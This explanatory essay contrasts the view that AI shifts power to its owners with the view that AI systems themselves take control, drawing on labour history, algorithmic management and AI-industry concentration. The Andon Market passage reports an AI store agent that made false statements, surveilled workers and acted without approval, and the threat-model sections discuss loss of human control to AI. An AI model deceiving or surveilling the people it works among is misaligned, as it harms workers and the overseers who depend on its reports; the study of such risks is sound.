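# Whether humans are disempowered by AI systems themselves or by those who own them

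## What is the disagreement about?

Many people who study artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to take power away from most people, but they disagree about where that power will go. Political-economy critics, the scholars and campaigners who explain AI's effects by ownership, labour relations and corporate or state power, say it will go to the companies, employers and governments that control the machines. Theorists of gradual disempowerment say competition will push those same organisations to hand one decision after another to AI, until no human controls the result. They call the process gradual because it involves no sudden seizure of power. In their account, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them step by step in each.

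### A retailer and its agent

Suppose shareholders own an online retailer and a chief executive runs it for them. A small office of buyers and managers chooses the stock, sets prices and schedules the larger warehouse staff who pack orders. The company then installs an AI agent, an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through software tools with little supervision. Its task is to raise profit. The agent reads sales figures and rivals' websites, changes prices through the day, orders from suppliers and sends each packer a schedule. For the first months a manager approves every change. Later she approves changes in batches, and eventually she looks only at the ones the software flags. After two years the company has laid off most of its buyers, and its rivals use agents too.

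The owner-power view holds that AI takes power from most people and gives it to those who own or command it. Someone with this view would point out that the staff have lost their leverage over the company. The buyers used to know things the company needed and could take that knowledge elsewhere, and the packers used to bargain over their hours with a manager who depended on their goodwill. Now the money saved on wages goes to the shareholders, and fewer people are in a position to refuse the chief executive's orders. On this view, the agent is a tool that works towards a profit target people chose, and they could have chosen a different one.

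The AI-power view holds that control passes to AI systems, or to processes that they run, so that owners lose it too. The chief executive has the right to overrule any price, but the agent changes thousands of prices a day, and nobody left in the office could set them by hand. If she holds the changes back for review, her customers go to a rival who does not, so she lets them through. The buyers and packers have lost power, as the critics say, but on this view she and the shareholders are losing it too. It passes to the agent, or to the competition among many firms' agents, and this can happen without any agent seeking power.

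A third position comes from science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make, use and contest technologies. This position holds that power lies in the arrangement that connects the shareholders and the software to the packers, the suppliers, the sales data and the warehouse. Actor-network theory, an approach within STS, treats every action, including a price change, as the joint product of linked people and things.

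Retailers have begun to build parts of this example. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants’ jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) describes software that works out what to order and bargains with suppliers. Pactum, which sells negotiating agents, claims that Walmart has used them to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. The closest match to the whole example is Andon Market, a physical shop in San Francisco where an agent named Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by giving them businesses to run, signed a three-year lease, gave the agent $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit, which it has not done. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that the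 agent ordered 1,000 toilet-bowl covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them out in the shop.

Headlines oversimplify who makes the decisions in the shop. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the name of the agent, Luna, lists stock orders and schedule changes that no human approved beforehand. The post is the system's own output, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the press reports. The agent had also written an attendance policy, then lost track of it while one employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts. It recommended dismissing the employee only after people at the lab told it to look up its own rules, and they reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The lab also employs everyone who works in the shop. So the agent made the routine choices, the owner kept the power to end someone's job, and the staff had little say in either. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers,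 and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich states, classes the agent's surveillance of workers and its false statements as harms that have already happened.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of the lab, has made forecasts that fit both camps' arguments. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that he expects top executives to keep their jobs with few people working under them, which is close to what the critics fear. Petersson also expects companies with no human staff to undercut those that still have people, which is the pressure the other camp's argument relies on. He is not a neutral forecaster, because his business is running such experiments.

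### Owners and alignment

The owner of an AI system is the person or body with the legal right to direct it and take its proceeds: shareholders, executives who act for them, or a state. States are included because power can concentrate in them as easily as in companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes companies that build on their lead in data and computing power, and states that build on surveillance and automated administration, and predicts much the same result for everyone else in both cases.

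A business and the AI that runs it can have different owners. Luna runs on a model owned by the AI developer Anthropic, while Andon Labs directs the shop. The imaginary retailer may likewise rent the AI that runs its business. The packers would then work under two sets of owners, whose interests might differ.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system, or an institution, does what given people want, so a claim about alignment needs to specify which people. An agent that schedules staff only for the minutes they are needed may be very well aligned with shareholders but badly aligned with packers, who want to know their shifts in advance. The critics mostly object to systems that serve their owners too well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the fullest statement of the AI-power view, instead argues that economies, cultures and states can also be misaligned,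 drifting away from what people want even while each AI system follows its instructions exactly.

### Two claims, either of which could be false

The owner-power view is that most people lose power as AI spreads, while owners gain power and keep it because they can redirect or withdraw their systems when they choose. The view is false if workers, consumers and voters keep their influence, or if owners try to change course and find that they cannot. It requires very little of the technology. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI can shift power among people without acting independently, since surveillance, prediction and persuasion extend the reach of whoever controls them. Sociologists of work and scholars of corporate power hold versions of this view, as does the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), whose statement places accountability with the builders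 of AI systems rather than with the systems themselves.

According to the AI-power view, owners lose power too. In this account, competition makes them delegate decisions to AI systems, delegation leaves them unable to control what those systems do, and they cannot take the decisions back without unbearable losses. The view is false if owners who have delegated nearly everything can still change what their systems do and stay in business. Kulveit and colleagues, from AI research and neighbouring fields, set out the case in six linked claims. They do not deny that a small group of people might gather power, but they write that existing debate often considers only that possibility, and that a great deal of power may in effect pass to AI systems at the expense of humans in general.

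Many people hold parts of both views. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts, one of whom imagines people handing their decisions to tools owned by the top two AI companies. The users get worse at thinking for themselves, and the two companies gain influence. Both camps could accept this scenario, but they disagree about whether the companies would keep control of the tools.

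### What it means to lose power

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes two of the several meanings of "power". "Power over" someone is the ability to get that person to do what he or she would not otherwise do, and "power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things. Having power over people does not always disempower them. A basketball coach, for example, directs the team with its consent and for its good. One person can also gain "power to" without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich and leave the patients able to do more than before. So rising profits at the retailer do not by themselves show that the packers have lost anything, and a claim that they have must explain how the retailer's gain led to the packers' loss.

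Bales then distinguishes three forms of disempowerment. Domination is subjection to illegitimate power. The packers suffer it if their hours can change at any moment and nobody has to answer to them for the change. Bales also reports a view on which the mere ability to do this is enough, even if nobody uses it. Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful projects. A buyer who loses her job and finds that every other retailer has also installed an agent is moving towards incapacitation. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's collective influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. This would take the same change across most firms and governments, not just in one shop.

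Bales devised these terms for a scenario in which AI systems actively seize power, and he sets aside the case in which a group of humans uses AI to do so. Domination and incapacitation describe life under a human ruler equally well, but disenfranchisement does not. He defines it to exclude rule by a single human dictator, because a human would still be in control. If the owner-power view is right, billions of people may be dominated and incapacitated without humanity being disenfranchised, though most of them would find little comfort in that. If the AI-power view is right, humanity is disenfranchised too, and the owners lose their say along with the people they used to employ.

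People can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and adds that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. The retailer's chief executive may control the year's profit target but not the price of a kettle. Whether she has "lost control" depends on which of these one asks about, and whether the lower level matters depends on how it affects the higher. The paper also argues that people can lose control through mere disruption by AI, without any AI system gaining what they have lost. If ten retailers' agents react to one another's prices until the whole market becomes unstable, there may be no answer to who took the power.

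Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Disempowerment is relative when people remain comfortable, or even grow richer, while their share of influence shrinks. They might live on dividends or a basic income, for example, while AI systems make more and more of the economic decisions. Disempowerment is absolute when people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. For culture, the paper offers a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways as vigorous as it has ever been, but whose cultures remain at the margin of the states around them. In politics, a relative loss would leave elections in place, but citizens "and even politicians" could no longer influence the important decisions. An absolute loss would leave people subject to laws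 they could not follow without a machine's help, and to a state that treats them as an inconvenience.

The retailer's chief executive could suffer a relative loss and hardly notice, so long as her dividends kept rising.

### Four outcomes

Once one asks of both groups, the owners and everyone else, whether they lose power, four outcomes need telling apart.

1. Most people lose power and owners gain it. The retailer's shareholders preside over a nearly empty company and could still change its course tomorrow. For this to count as lasting power concentration, more has to be true than that a few people hold a great deal: as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues, one must also explain why the usual means of correction fail.

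2. Everyone loses power. The shareholders receive their dividends, or perhaps in the end do not, and in neither case can they alter what the company does.

3. Owners gain first and lose later. Kulveit and colleagues cite a historical parallel from the writer Beren Millidge: England's landed aristocracy entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs all the same. Owning the land was not enough once the economy around it had changed.

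4. Neither group suffers a great loss. Agents may stay too unreliable to run much, or law and politics may hold them and their owners in check. *How to Count AIs* (2026), an article on legal liability for AI agents, accepts that the returns may well go to the few companies that own the technology, and replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Bales, for his part, guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk. Individual buyers and packers may still lose their jobs in such a world, but people in general do not lose their hold on the economy and the state.

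The dispute is hard to settle by observation because owners may gain first and lose later. In the early years, that outcome would look the same as one in which the owners win. Profits would rise, payrolls would shrink, and a chief executive who had not yet tried to overrule the company's AI agent on anything important would have no reason to think she couldn't.

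## How have owners used machines to control work?

The owner-power view is much older than AI. Karl Marx based an early version on the English cotton mills, and twentieth-century scholars extended it to offices, machine shops, roads and tomato fields. None of the machines they studied could pursue a goal. If owners could use those machines to take power from workers, AI systems could have the same effect without aims of their own.

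### A weapon against strikes

Marx argued in *Capital, Volume One* (1867) that machinery lets an employer do part of his workers' work for less and break their strikes. He called it "the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes" and thought one could write quite a history of inventions made since 1830 solely for that purpose. His main example was the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that let mill owners discharge most of the men and keep adolescents and children.

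Much of Marx's evidence came from people who approved of using machines to control workers. James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, told a commission on trade unions about the machinery he introduced after the long engineers' strikes of 1851. Once the machine guided its own tool, a boy could watch over work that used to need a skilled mechanic. Nasmyth cut the number of grown men he employed from 1,500 to 750, and his profits rose considerably. Andrew Ure, who wrote in praise of the factory system, said of the spinning mule that when capital enlists science, "the refractory hand of labour will always be taught docility". Both men were boasting, so their statements are good evidence of what some employers wanted but little evidence of how many wanted it. Marx's figures for the cotton industry point to another motive. Between 1861 and 1868 Britain lost 338 cotton factories and about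 50,000 mill jobs while the number of spindles rose by 1.6 million, so fewer owners held more machinery. The cotton crisis caused by the American Civil War prompted these changes, and strikes had little to do with them.

Marx used an imaginary carpet factory to dispute the claim, made by economists of his time, that machinery frees capital to employ the workers it displaces. The owner pays 100 workers £30 a year each, then dismisses 50 of them and spends the £1,500 he saves on a machine. That leaves nothing to hire anyone with. If the machine cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would pay for about 16 workers at most, and fewer once some of it went on materials. The others must wait for new investment elsewhere, and meanwhile they enlarge the pool of workers available to employers. Marx granted that machinery could raise employment in other industries, but the carpet-makers would still have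 lost the trade that gave them bargaining power.

He did not blame the machines. Machinery by itself shortens the hours of labour, he wrote, and in the service of capital it lengthens them. Critics of AI who say that the agent is only a tool, and that the trouble lies with the people who set its target, are making much the same distinction. (Elsewhere in the book Marx treats capital as a process that moves of its own accord and drives the capitalist along with it, which is closer to the AI-power view.)

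### Planning the work and doing it

An employer who hires someone for a day buys that person's time, but still has to get them to do the work. As long as the worker knows the job better than the employer does, the worker has considerable control over its pace. Labour process theory studies how employers turn hired time into completed work, and how machines help them direct it. According to the retrospective *Braverman and Labor and Monopoly Capital*, the theory's founding text was written by Braverman, who was never a professor.

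In *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, Braverman (1974) argued that employers had closed this gap by separating the planning of work from its execution. Their model was scientific management, devised by the American engineer Frederick Taylor to end "systematic soldiering", the practice of workers holding their output down together. To do so, he moved knowledge of the job from workers into management's handbooks, so that managers could prescribe each task in detail. Through this process, which sociologists call deskilling, workers who only carry out instructions need less training, cost less and are easier to replace.

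Braverman disputed the view, held by many of his contemporaries, that the workforce was growing more skilled. According to an article in the journal International Socialism, he applied his argument to white-collar staff as well as factory workers. The imaginary retailer's buyers and packers would both fit his account well. The buyers lost their leverage over the company once an agent could deal with suppliers, and the packers get their schedules from a system they had no part in planning.

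### Two ways to automate a machine tool

Braverman described a tendency across whole industries. Testing whether managers chose machines for control requires a case in which they could choose between two. In *Social choice in machine design*, the historian David Noble (1979) reconstructed such a case in the American metalworking industry from trade journals, company files and interviews with the engineers who had built both machines.

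A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal parts to shape. In the 1940s machinists ran these tools with cranks and levers and corrected them by what they saw, heard and felt. Car factories could use fixed automatic equipment because they made the same part in huge numbers. Machine shops made small batches of many different parts, so an automatic machine tool needed instructions that could change with each job. Engineers had already learned from wartime work on aiming guns how to make a machine follow signals from a tape, but getting the instructions onto the tape was harder.

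In 1946 and 1947, General Electric (GE), a toolmaker called Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed a system for automating machine tools called record-playback. A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded its movements on magnetic tape. The shop then played the tape back to make more parts. The recording captured the machinist's skill, and the shop needed neither mathematics nor a computer to use the system.

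Numerical control began with John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan. He sold the idea to the US Air Force in 1949, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) demonstrated a working machine in 1952. The process had no formal place for the machinist's knowledge, and nobody needed to make a first part by hand. A programmer used the engineering drawing to describe the part mathematically, worked out the cutting tool's path along up to five axes, and broke this path into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions.

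Numerical control won out over record-playback, which small firms never saw. Noble gives several ordinary reasons. The Air Force wanted complicated aircraft parts that record-playback could not produce. Numerical control was also expected to save more on the jigs and templates that shops had to make and store. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and paid for more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories. With the Air Force as their customer, toolmakers and aircraft companies had little reason to look for the cheaper method.

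The engineers also told Noble that people who saw record-playback demonstrated noticed at once that it left the machinist in charge. One of them asked for something "that will do what we say, not what we do". A GE consultant who had worked on both systems explained that numerical control let managers write down what they wanted and hand it to someone without having to argue. GE had just been through the biggest strike in its history, led by its machinists, and it kept its automation project secret. When Noble later asked two managers in Connecticut why their operators could not write their own programs, they first said that the work was too difficult. After he pointed out that the operators were already reading the tapes, one of the managers admitted that management did not want them to write programs.

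One company instead removed the foremen and the punch clock from a group working on the new machines, and let the workers schedule their own parts and learn some programming. Morale rose, and absenteeism and scrap fell. Management ended the experiment anyway, blaming the cost of extending the workers' bonus to other plants. A union official said the company was losing control over its workforce.

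Noble shows that record-playback was a workable alternative, and that some of the people choosing between the two systems cared a good deal about which one depended on the machinist. A 1968 British survey that he cites adds some support. Machinists there kept both their old pay scale and control of the whole job only where the shop used record-playback or a similar system that they could set themselves. But Noble has not shown that record-playback would have won if managers had been indifferent to who ran the machines. He admits that he stresses control because other histories leave it out, and his witnesses were looking back over twenty or thirty years.

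Owners do not all gain when a machine takes power from workers. The programming language that the Air Force made standard for numerical control needed large computers and mathematically trained staff. Aircraft companies could afford these because the government covered their costs, but most small metalworking firms could not and were shut out of military contracts. The owner of a small machine shop in 1960 might have had more to fear from numerical control than his machinists did.

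### What the machinists kept

The tape-controlled machines disappointed the managers who had chosen them. Managers had hoped to use the tape's running time to determine how long a job should take. But drills wander, cutters wear down, and a casting that bends in the clamp springs back when released, so someone had to keep correcting the cut. Firms that put unskilled workers on the machines soon saw their mistake, because a crash could wreck very expensive equipment. Many raised the job's official grade. Others kept the grade low but paid their most skilled men a premium to do the work, presumably hoping that the need for skill would one day disappear.

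Workers also kept holding back output. The machines had a dial that let the operator override the speed on the tape, and Noble reports that every dial in a shop was often set to 70 or 80 per cent. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 per cent. Others locked the dials, but then could not produce good parts, because operators needed them to correct the machine. Managers had formally taken the planning of the work away from machinists but still depended on them to complete it.

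### Workers resist and managers differ

The standard objection to Braverman is that he wrote as if employers got what they wanted, although workers resist and managers do not all want the same thing. Noble, who shared most of Braverman's politics, makes part of this objection too. He says that Braverman, in discussing numerical control, tended to infer what happened on the shop floor from what management had intended.

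Noble found the same kinds of computer-controlled machine at a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, as at GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, but the operators in Kongsberg had more control over them. GE forbade its operators to edit the programs and often locked the controls. In Kongsberg, operators routinely edited the programs, sometimes changed their whole structure, and saved the corrected versions for next time once a programmer had approved them. One programmer told Noble that he didn't mind, because the operator knew best. In an exchange of letters in the *New York Review of Books*, Kuttner, who ran a company in the machine-tool business, objected that the aerospace plants Noble studied held less than a tenth of the installed machines, and that numerical control made workers in small shops more skilled. Fallows, who had reviewed Noble's later book on the subject, admired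 its history but found the implied link between automation and oppression much less persuasive.

Braverman expected some of this criticism. His introduction limits the book to the conditions employers impose, leaving out what workers think and do about them, and he knew readers would object. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) adds that he used the introduction to answer the charge of nostalgia for craft work before anyone had made it.

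A better reply comes from Noble's own account, in which social relations shape a machine twice. First, the people with power choose which machine to build. Then workers and managers struggle over how to use it. The machinists did well in the second stage but had no part in the first, and they could hardly defend record-playback when they had never heard of it. So resistance affects how much control an owner gets from a machine, but it comes too late to affect which machines are available.

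Kongsberg was an exception because its workers took part in the first stage. Norway's metalworkers' union hired the national computing centre to study the new technology on its behalf, and later won agreements that gave it a say in decisions about new systems. The factory had a "data shop steward" who checked each proposed system for features that would let managers measure individual workers. Noble calls this unusual even for Norway. He told Multinational Monitor (1984) that when he returned some years later, the plant had filled up with equipment designed to eliminate workers. The union said it was strong enough to control staffing, and laughed when he asked if it knew the story of the Trojan horse. In the preface to a reissue of his longer study, *Forces of Production* (2011), he wrote that the promise of the 1970s labour movement had vanished before he finished the book.

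This evidence shows that automation need not deskill workers. It is consistent with the more modest claim that owners choose machines partly for control, and that workers can change the result only when they already have power of their own.

### Bridges and tomato harvesters

Langdon Winner, a political theorist who had already written about the fear of runaway technology in *Autonomous Technology*, took the argument outside the workplace. His 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* distinguishes two ways in which an object can be political. The design or arrangement of a device can settle a dispute within a community, or a technology can require a particular kind of political relationship, or at least fit it much better than others. His clearest example of the second is the atom bomb, which is so dangerous that any society possessing it needs a strict chain of command.

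If the politics of the retailer's AI agent come from its design, the company could have used one that tells packers their shifts two weeks ahead. But if such an agent works well only when a few people at the top direct it, changing its design or even its owner would make much less difference.

Winner's most famous example of a design that settled a dispute is a set of about two hundred low bridges on Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Robert Moses, who built New York's roads and parks for half a century, supposedly kept them low so that buses could not bring poor and Black New Yorkers without cars to the beaches. The story may well be false. Joerges's *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* concludes that it is counterfactual. A 2006 blog post, *you say tomato and i say oppression*, relays the factual case from another critique: buses in the 1920s were not twelve feet high,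 other highway structures in the city were just as low, and the claim about Moses's motive came from a single assistant whom his biographer had interviewed. In a preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner cites a man named Koppelman, who recalled that the bridges were meant to keep poor residents of the inner city away from Jones Beach. Winner adds that, whatever one thinks of the bridges, they can inspire readers to look for other examples. Koppelman's recollection is weak evidence of someone else's intention, so the bridges are best left out of the argument.

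The tomato harvester is a stronger case because it does not depend on anyone's motives. From the late 1940s, researchers at the University of California developed a machine to replace hand-picking. It cut the cost of the harvest, but tomato growing became concentrated on larger farms, and many people who had made their living from the crop had to find other work. The researchers were working on a problem that mattered to big growers, and their solution also determined which growers stayed in business. Winner's essay also describes Cyrus McCormick's factory for harvesting machines, where new moulding equipment did a worse job than the skilled workers it replaced. McCormick wanted to get rid of those workers, most of whom belonged to the union.

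### Software as the manager

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or dismiss workers. It seems to combine Taylor's detailed work instructions with the foreman's job of enforcing them. The writer Cory Doctorow calls a worker managed this way a "reverse centaur". If Braverman's tradition is right, employers should be using such software widely, and it should move both knowledge and money from workers to owners.

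Algorithmic management is widely used. *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports an OECD survey for which the polling firm Ipsos telephoned 6,047 mid-level managers in the summer of 2024, all at firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. In the United States, 90 per cent said their firm had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79 per cent in the four European countries and 40 per cent in Japan.

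These figures are high partly because the definition is broad, as the OECD acknowledges in its summary. The survey listed 15 uses, including software that draws up a rota, and none of them has to involve AI. The countries differ more clearly on narrower questions. Tools that evaluate workers, by setting targets or rewarding and punishing performance, are about as common in American firms as tools of any other kind, but only 35 per cent of firms in the European countries had them, and 11 per cent in Japan. Firms in every country were more willing to let software reward good work than punish bad work. Outside the United States, staff resistance was the second most common reason, after cost, that managers gave for not having any such tools. The objection to Braverman therefore holds here too, because managers differ and workers' resistance still deters some of them.

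The best evidence of what happens to workers' pay, which a survey of managers cannot show, comes from drivers for Uber, the ride-hailing company. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford-led study, uses records that 258 British drivers demanded from Uber under data protection law. The records cover more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

Uber used to take a fixed share of each fare in Britain, first 20 per cent and later 25. In February 2023 it began introducing "dynamic pricing", starting in London, under which software sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip. Uber's median share then rose from 25 to 29 per cent, and on some trips it took more than half. The mean share stayed at 25 per cent because Uber lost money on trips where the driver earned more than the passenger paid, so the company could say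 that its cut had not changed.

Yet Uber's revenue per hour of trip time, after paying the driver, rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 to £11.70. This can happen even when Uber's average percentage share stays the same. Suppose that Uber takes nothing from a £10 fare and half of a £40 fare. Its average share is still 25 per cent, but it keeps £20 of the £50, instead of the £12.50 it would have kept by taking a quarter of each fare. Binns and colleagues found in the real data that Uber took a larger share of higher fares, and that drivers earned less per minute on them.

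By contrast, drivers' average pay fell from £22.20 an hour to £19.06 after inflation between the year before the change and the year after, counting the time they spent waiting for a job, as a British employment tribunal did. Of the 114 drivers who worked throughout both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more.

The study cannot prove that dynamic pricing caused all of this. The drivers were volunteers from among about 100,000 in the country, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to join. More drivers may also have been competing for the same passengers, as several interviewees believed. The changes in Uber's share are harder to attribute to these factors, because they follow directly from how the company now sets fares and pay.

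Drivers lost information as well as money. After the change, Uber removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly statements, and it forbids drivers to ask passengers what they paid. Drivers could not work out how the fare for a single trip was split, whereas the machinists in Noble's shops knew things about the work that their managers did not. Binns and colleagues also argue that dynamic pricing made drivers' years of experience worthless. When they used a statistical model trained on one year's trips to predict pay in the next, its accuracy collapsed in 2023. This is the weakest of their findings, because a model trained on trips from 2017 predicted pay in 2023 quite well, and one trained on 2019 did the same for 2024. The collapse may therefore be partly due to an unstable model. Models trained on trips made since the change also work well, and Binns and colleagues accept that drivers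 could learn the new pattern in time.

### Managers who cannot follow the software

Six in ten managers in the OECD survey thought the software improved their decisions, partly because it gave them more information and more freedom to decide. But nearly two-thirds of those who used it had noticed at least one problem in their own workplace. The most common problem, reported by 28 per cent, was that nobody could say who was accountable for a wrong decision. Twenty-seven per cent said they could not follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and the same share thought it did too little to protect workers' health.

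In Braverman's theory, the knowledge that workers lose goes to management. Numerical control mostly fitted this, because the programmers in the office could read the tape even if they had never cut metal. The theory does not quite account for the survey, in which the knowledge has left the shop floor without reaching about a quarter of the managers.

These were mid-level managers, who neither own the firm nor write its software, and their employers may be doing to them what earlier employers did to machinists. Someone higher up, or a supplier, may fully understand the system. It is also possible that nobody in the firm understands it, and that the owner has gained control over the staff by relying on a system he or she cannot check. Owners and top executives were not asked the question, so the survey is consistent with both explanations.

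Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026) summarises Stanford research into 4 million job applications that one supplier's software had screened for 156 employers. The researchers found clear racial disparities, but only when they broke the figures down. The supplier's own audits had pooled the results and shown no bias. The software gave employers a cheap way to reject applicants, and because so many used it, it could shut one person out of many jobs at once. Employers who trusted the audits did not know about the disparities in their own rejections.

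Employers who didn't understand their hiring systems could still have cancelled the contracts. In such cases, the lack of understanding harms applicants much more than the employer. Uber changed how it pays drivers across Britain within a few months, and drivers told the researchers that they had agreed because they had no other option. The drivers' records don't show whether Uber could reverse the change as easily.

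## Why do today's critics say that AI serves those who own it?

The mill owners Marx wrote about bought their machines and ran them in their own buildings. An employer who adopts AI often rents it from another company, which may rent its computers from a third. Today's critics have therefore extended Braverman and Noble's argument about the workplace to the whole AI industry.

Critics argue that a few firms own the computing power, the data and the routes by which AI reaches customers. Those firms, together with the employers and governments that buy from them, decide where to use AI and on whom, and they collect most of the gains. Talk of autonomous machines, they say, hides these decisions by making them look like the work of the technology. *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) makes this full argument. It was written for the AI Now Institute, an American research group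 that campaigns against the power of large technology companies.

### Computing power and customers

Large AI models need more computing power than most developers can afford to build, so developers rent it over the internet from cloud companies. *Big Cloud Is Building Power Via Pervasive Investments* (Kim and Widder, 2025) reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Google control two thirds of this market. The three companies also own stakes in AI developers. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists Microsoft among the largest investors in OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and all three as significant investors in its rival Anthropic.

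The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, a chapter of the same report, describes the terms between Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in the first half of 2025. OpenAI paid Microsoft more than $1 billion a year for services and owed Microsoft a fifth of its own revenue. Other companies that wanted to build OpenAI's models into their products had to go through Microsoft's cloud. But each of these two owners had power over the other. OpenAI's board could invoke a clause that would cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology, and Microsoft was in a position to block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company.

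DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, put this first step to the test in January 2025 when it released a model that rivalled OpenAI's latest and had needed far less computing power. If the large firms' position depended on scarce computing power, cheap models should have weakened it. Shares in Nvidia, which designs the chips, fell by nearly 17 per cent in a day, but shares in Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. The institute argues that the large firms gain either way. When computing power is scarce, they can charge a lot for it. When it is cheap, their costs fall, more people use AI, and the firms that already have the customers can sell it to them. Google, for example, which a US court found in 2024 to have an illegal monopoly in search, has put its Gemini model into its search results.

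One day's share prices are weak evidence, and a theory in which the same firms benefit whatever happens is hard to refute. A developer that grew large without relying on any of these firms for data centres or customers would be evidence against it. Brennan and colleagues think start-ups cannot do this. They point out that OpenAI offered to buy Google's Chrome browser when the US government asked the court to make Google sell it.

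### Who uses AI on whom

The AI Now Institute's *Consulting the Record* argues that people more often encounter AI when someone else uses it on them than when they choose to open a chatbot. Its clearest example is a risk score that US immigration officials consult before they detain or release someone. At several points the agency set the score so that it never recommended release, which led to a lawsuit in 2020. An official could cite the score as a reason for detention, even though others in the agency had fixed the result in advance.

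Amazon tracks its warehouse workers to the minute and can dismiss anyone who accumulates 30 minutes of "time off task" on three separate days in a year. That includes time spent going to the toilet or helping a colleague lift a heavy package. In late 2024 a US Senate investigation found Amazon's workers almost twice as likely to be hurt. It blamed injury rates well above the industry's average on the software-driven quotas, which Amazon sets and could lower.

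However, the organisation that buys an AI system does not always control it. New York City commissioned a chatbot for residents and businesses, worked with Microsoft to build it, and put the city's name on it. The chatbot wrongly told one user that a company could legally dismiss an employee for complaining of sexual harassment. When the city tried to find out what data had gone into the chatbot, Microsoft replied that the information was proprietary, so the city could not inspect the system.

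Buyers may also have less choice than the critics' second step suggests. Data & Society (2026), another American research institute, observes in a primer that schools and hospitals find AI attractive after years of layoffs and budget cuts, and that technology companies offer it to fill the gaps. The AI Now Institute describes private firms that adopt AI out of fear of missing out, because every competitive company is now supposed to have an AI strategy. Both institutes treat this pressure as something powerful firms create and exploit, but a chief executive who did not want to give in to it would still face it.

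### Where the money goes

In late 2024 the payments company Klarna boasted that an OpenAI chatbot could do the work of 700 people in customer service. By 2025 it had cut its headcount by 38 per cent. The AI Now Institute suspects the boast was meant for investors, since Klarna was planning to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to be cautious about the figure of 700. The institute also cites research by Katie Wells and Funda Ustek Spilda on apps that offer shifts to nurses. The nurses bid against one another for work, which lowers their pay.

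Critics say that people other than AI's owners bear the losses. Power companies plan to spend billions on new plants and lines for data centres, but their contracts with these large customers last only two years on average. If demand for AI collapses, a technology firm can leave when its contract ends, and households will keep paying for what the power company built.

This third step fits the cloud companies better than the developers. Brennan and colleagues themselves report that OpenAI had lost $5 billion while investors valued it at $300 billion. As of mid-2025, the developers had gained market value and influence but not profit. The institute also selected harmful cases, so they cannot establish its claim that firms and governments "consistently" use AI in ways that make ordinary people's lives worse.

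The institute does not think automation must always work like this. It notes that American factories automated their machine tools around the Second World War while average wages rose and workers' share of national income held steady, because unions were strong and federal policy supported them. Noble's machinists were losing control over their work in the years after the war, so an employer can evidently take control of a job without keeping all the financial gains.

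### Reverse centaurs and accountability sinks

In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, the writer Cory Doctorow tries to explain why some people love working with AI and others find it hellish. He takes the term "centaur" from automation theory, where it means a person whom a machine assists. A "reverse centaur" is a person who assists a machine, and Doctorow uses the term for workers managed by software. He offers himself as an example of a centaur. He once wanted to quote a remark from a podcast but had forgotten which podcast it was, so he ran 30 hours of audio through a transcription model on his laptop and searched the text. He decided when to use the model and what to do with the result.

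Doctorow's example of a reverse centaur is a freelance writer who produced most of a 64-page summer supplement for the publisher Hearst. The supplement recommended books that a chatbot had made up. The journalist Jason Koebler, who used to compile similar lists as an intern, recalled that three interns worked on them under an experienced editor, and that fact-checkers reviewed their work. Hearst's freelancer was doing the work of dozens of people. Doctorow does not know whether anyone told the freelancer to use AI, but thinks nobody could have handled that workload without it.

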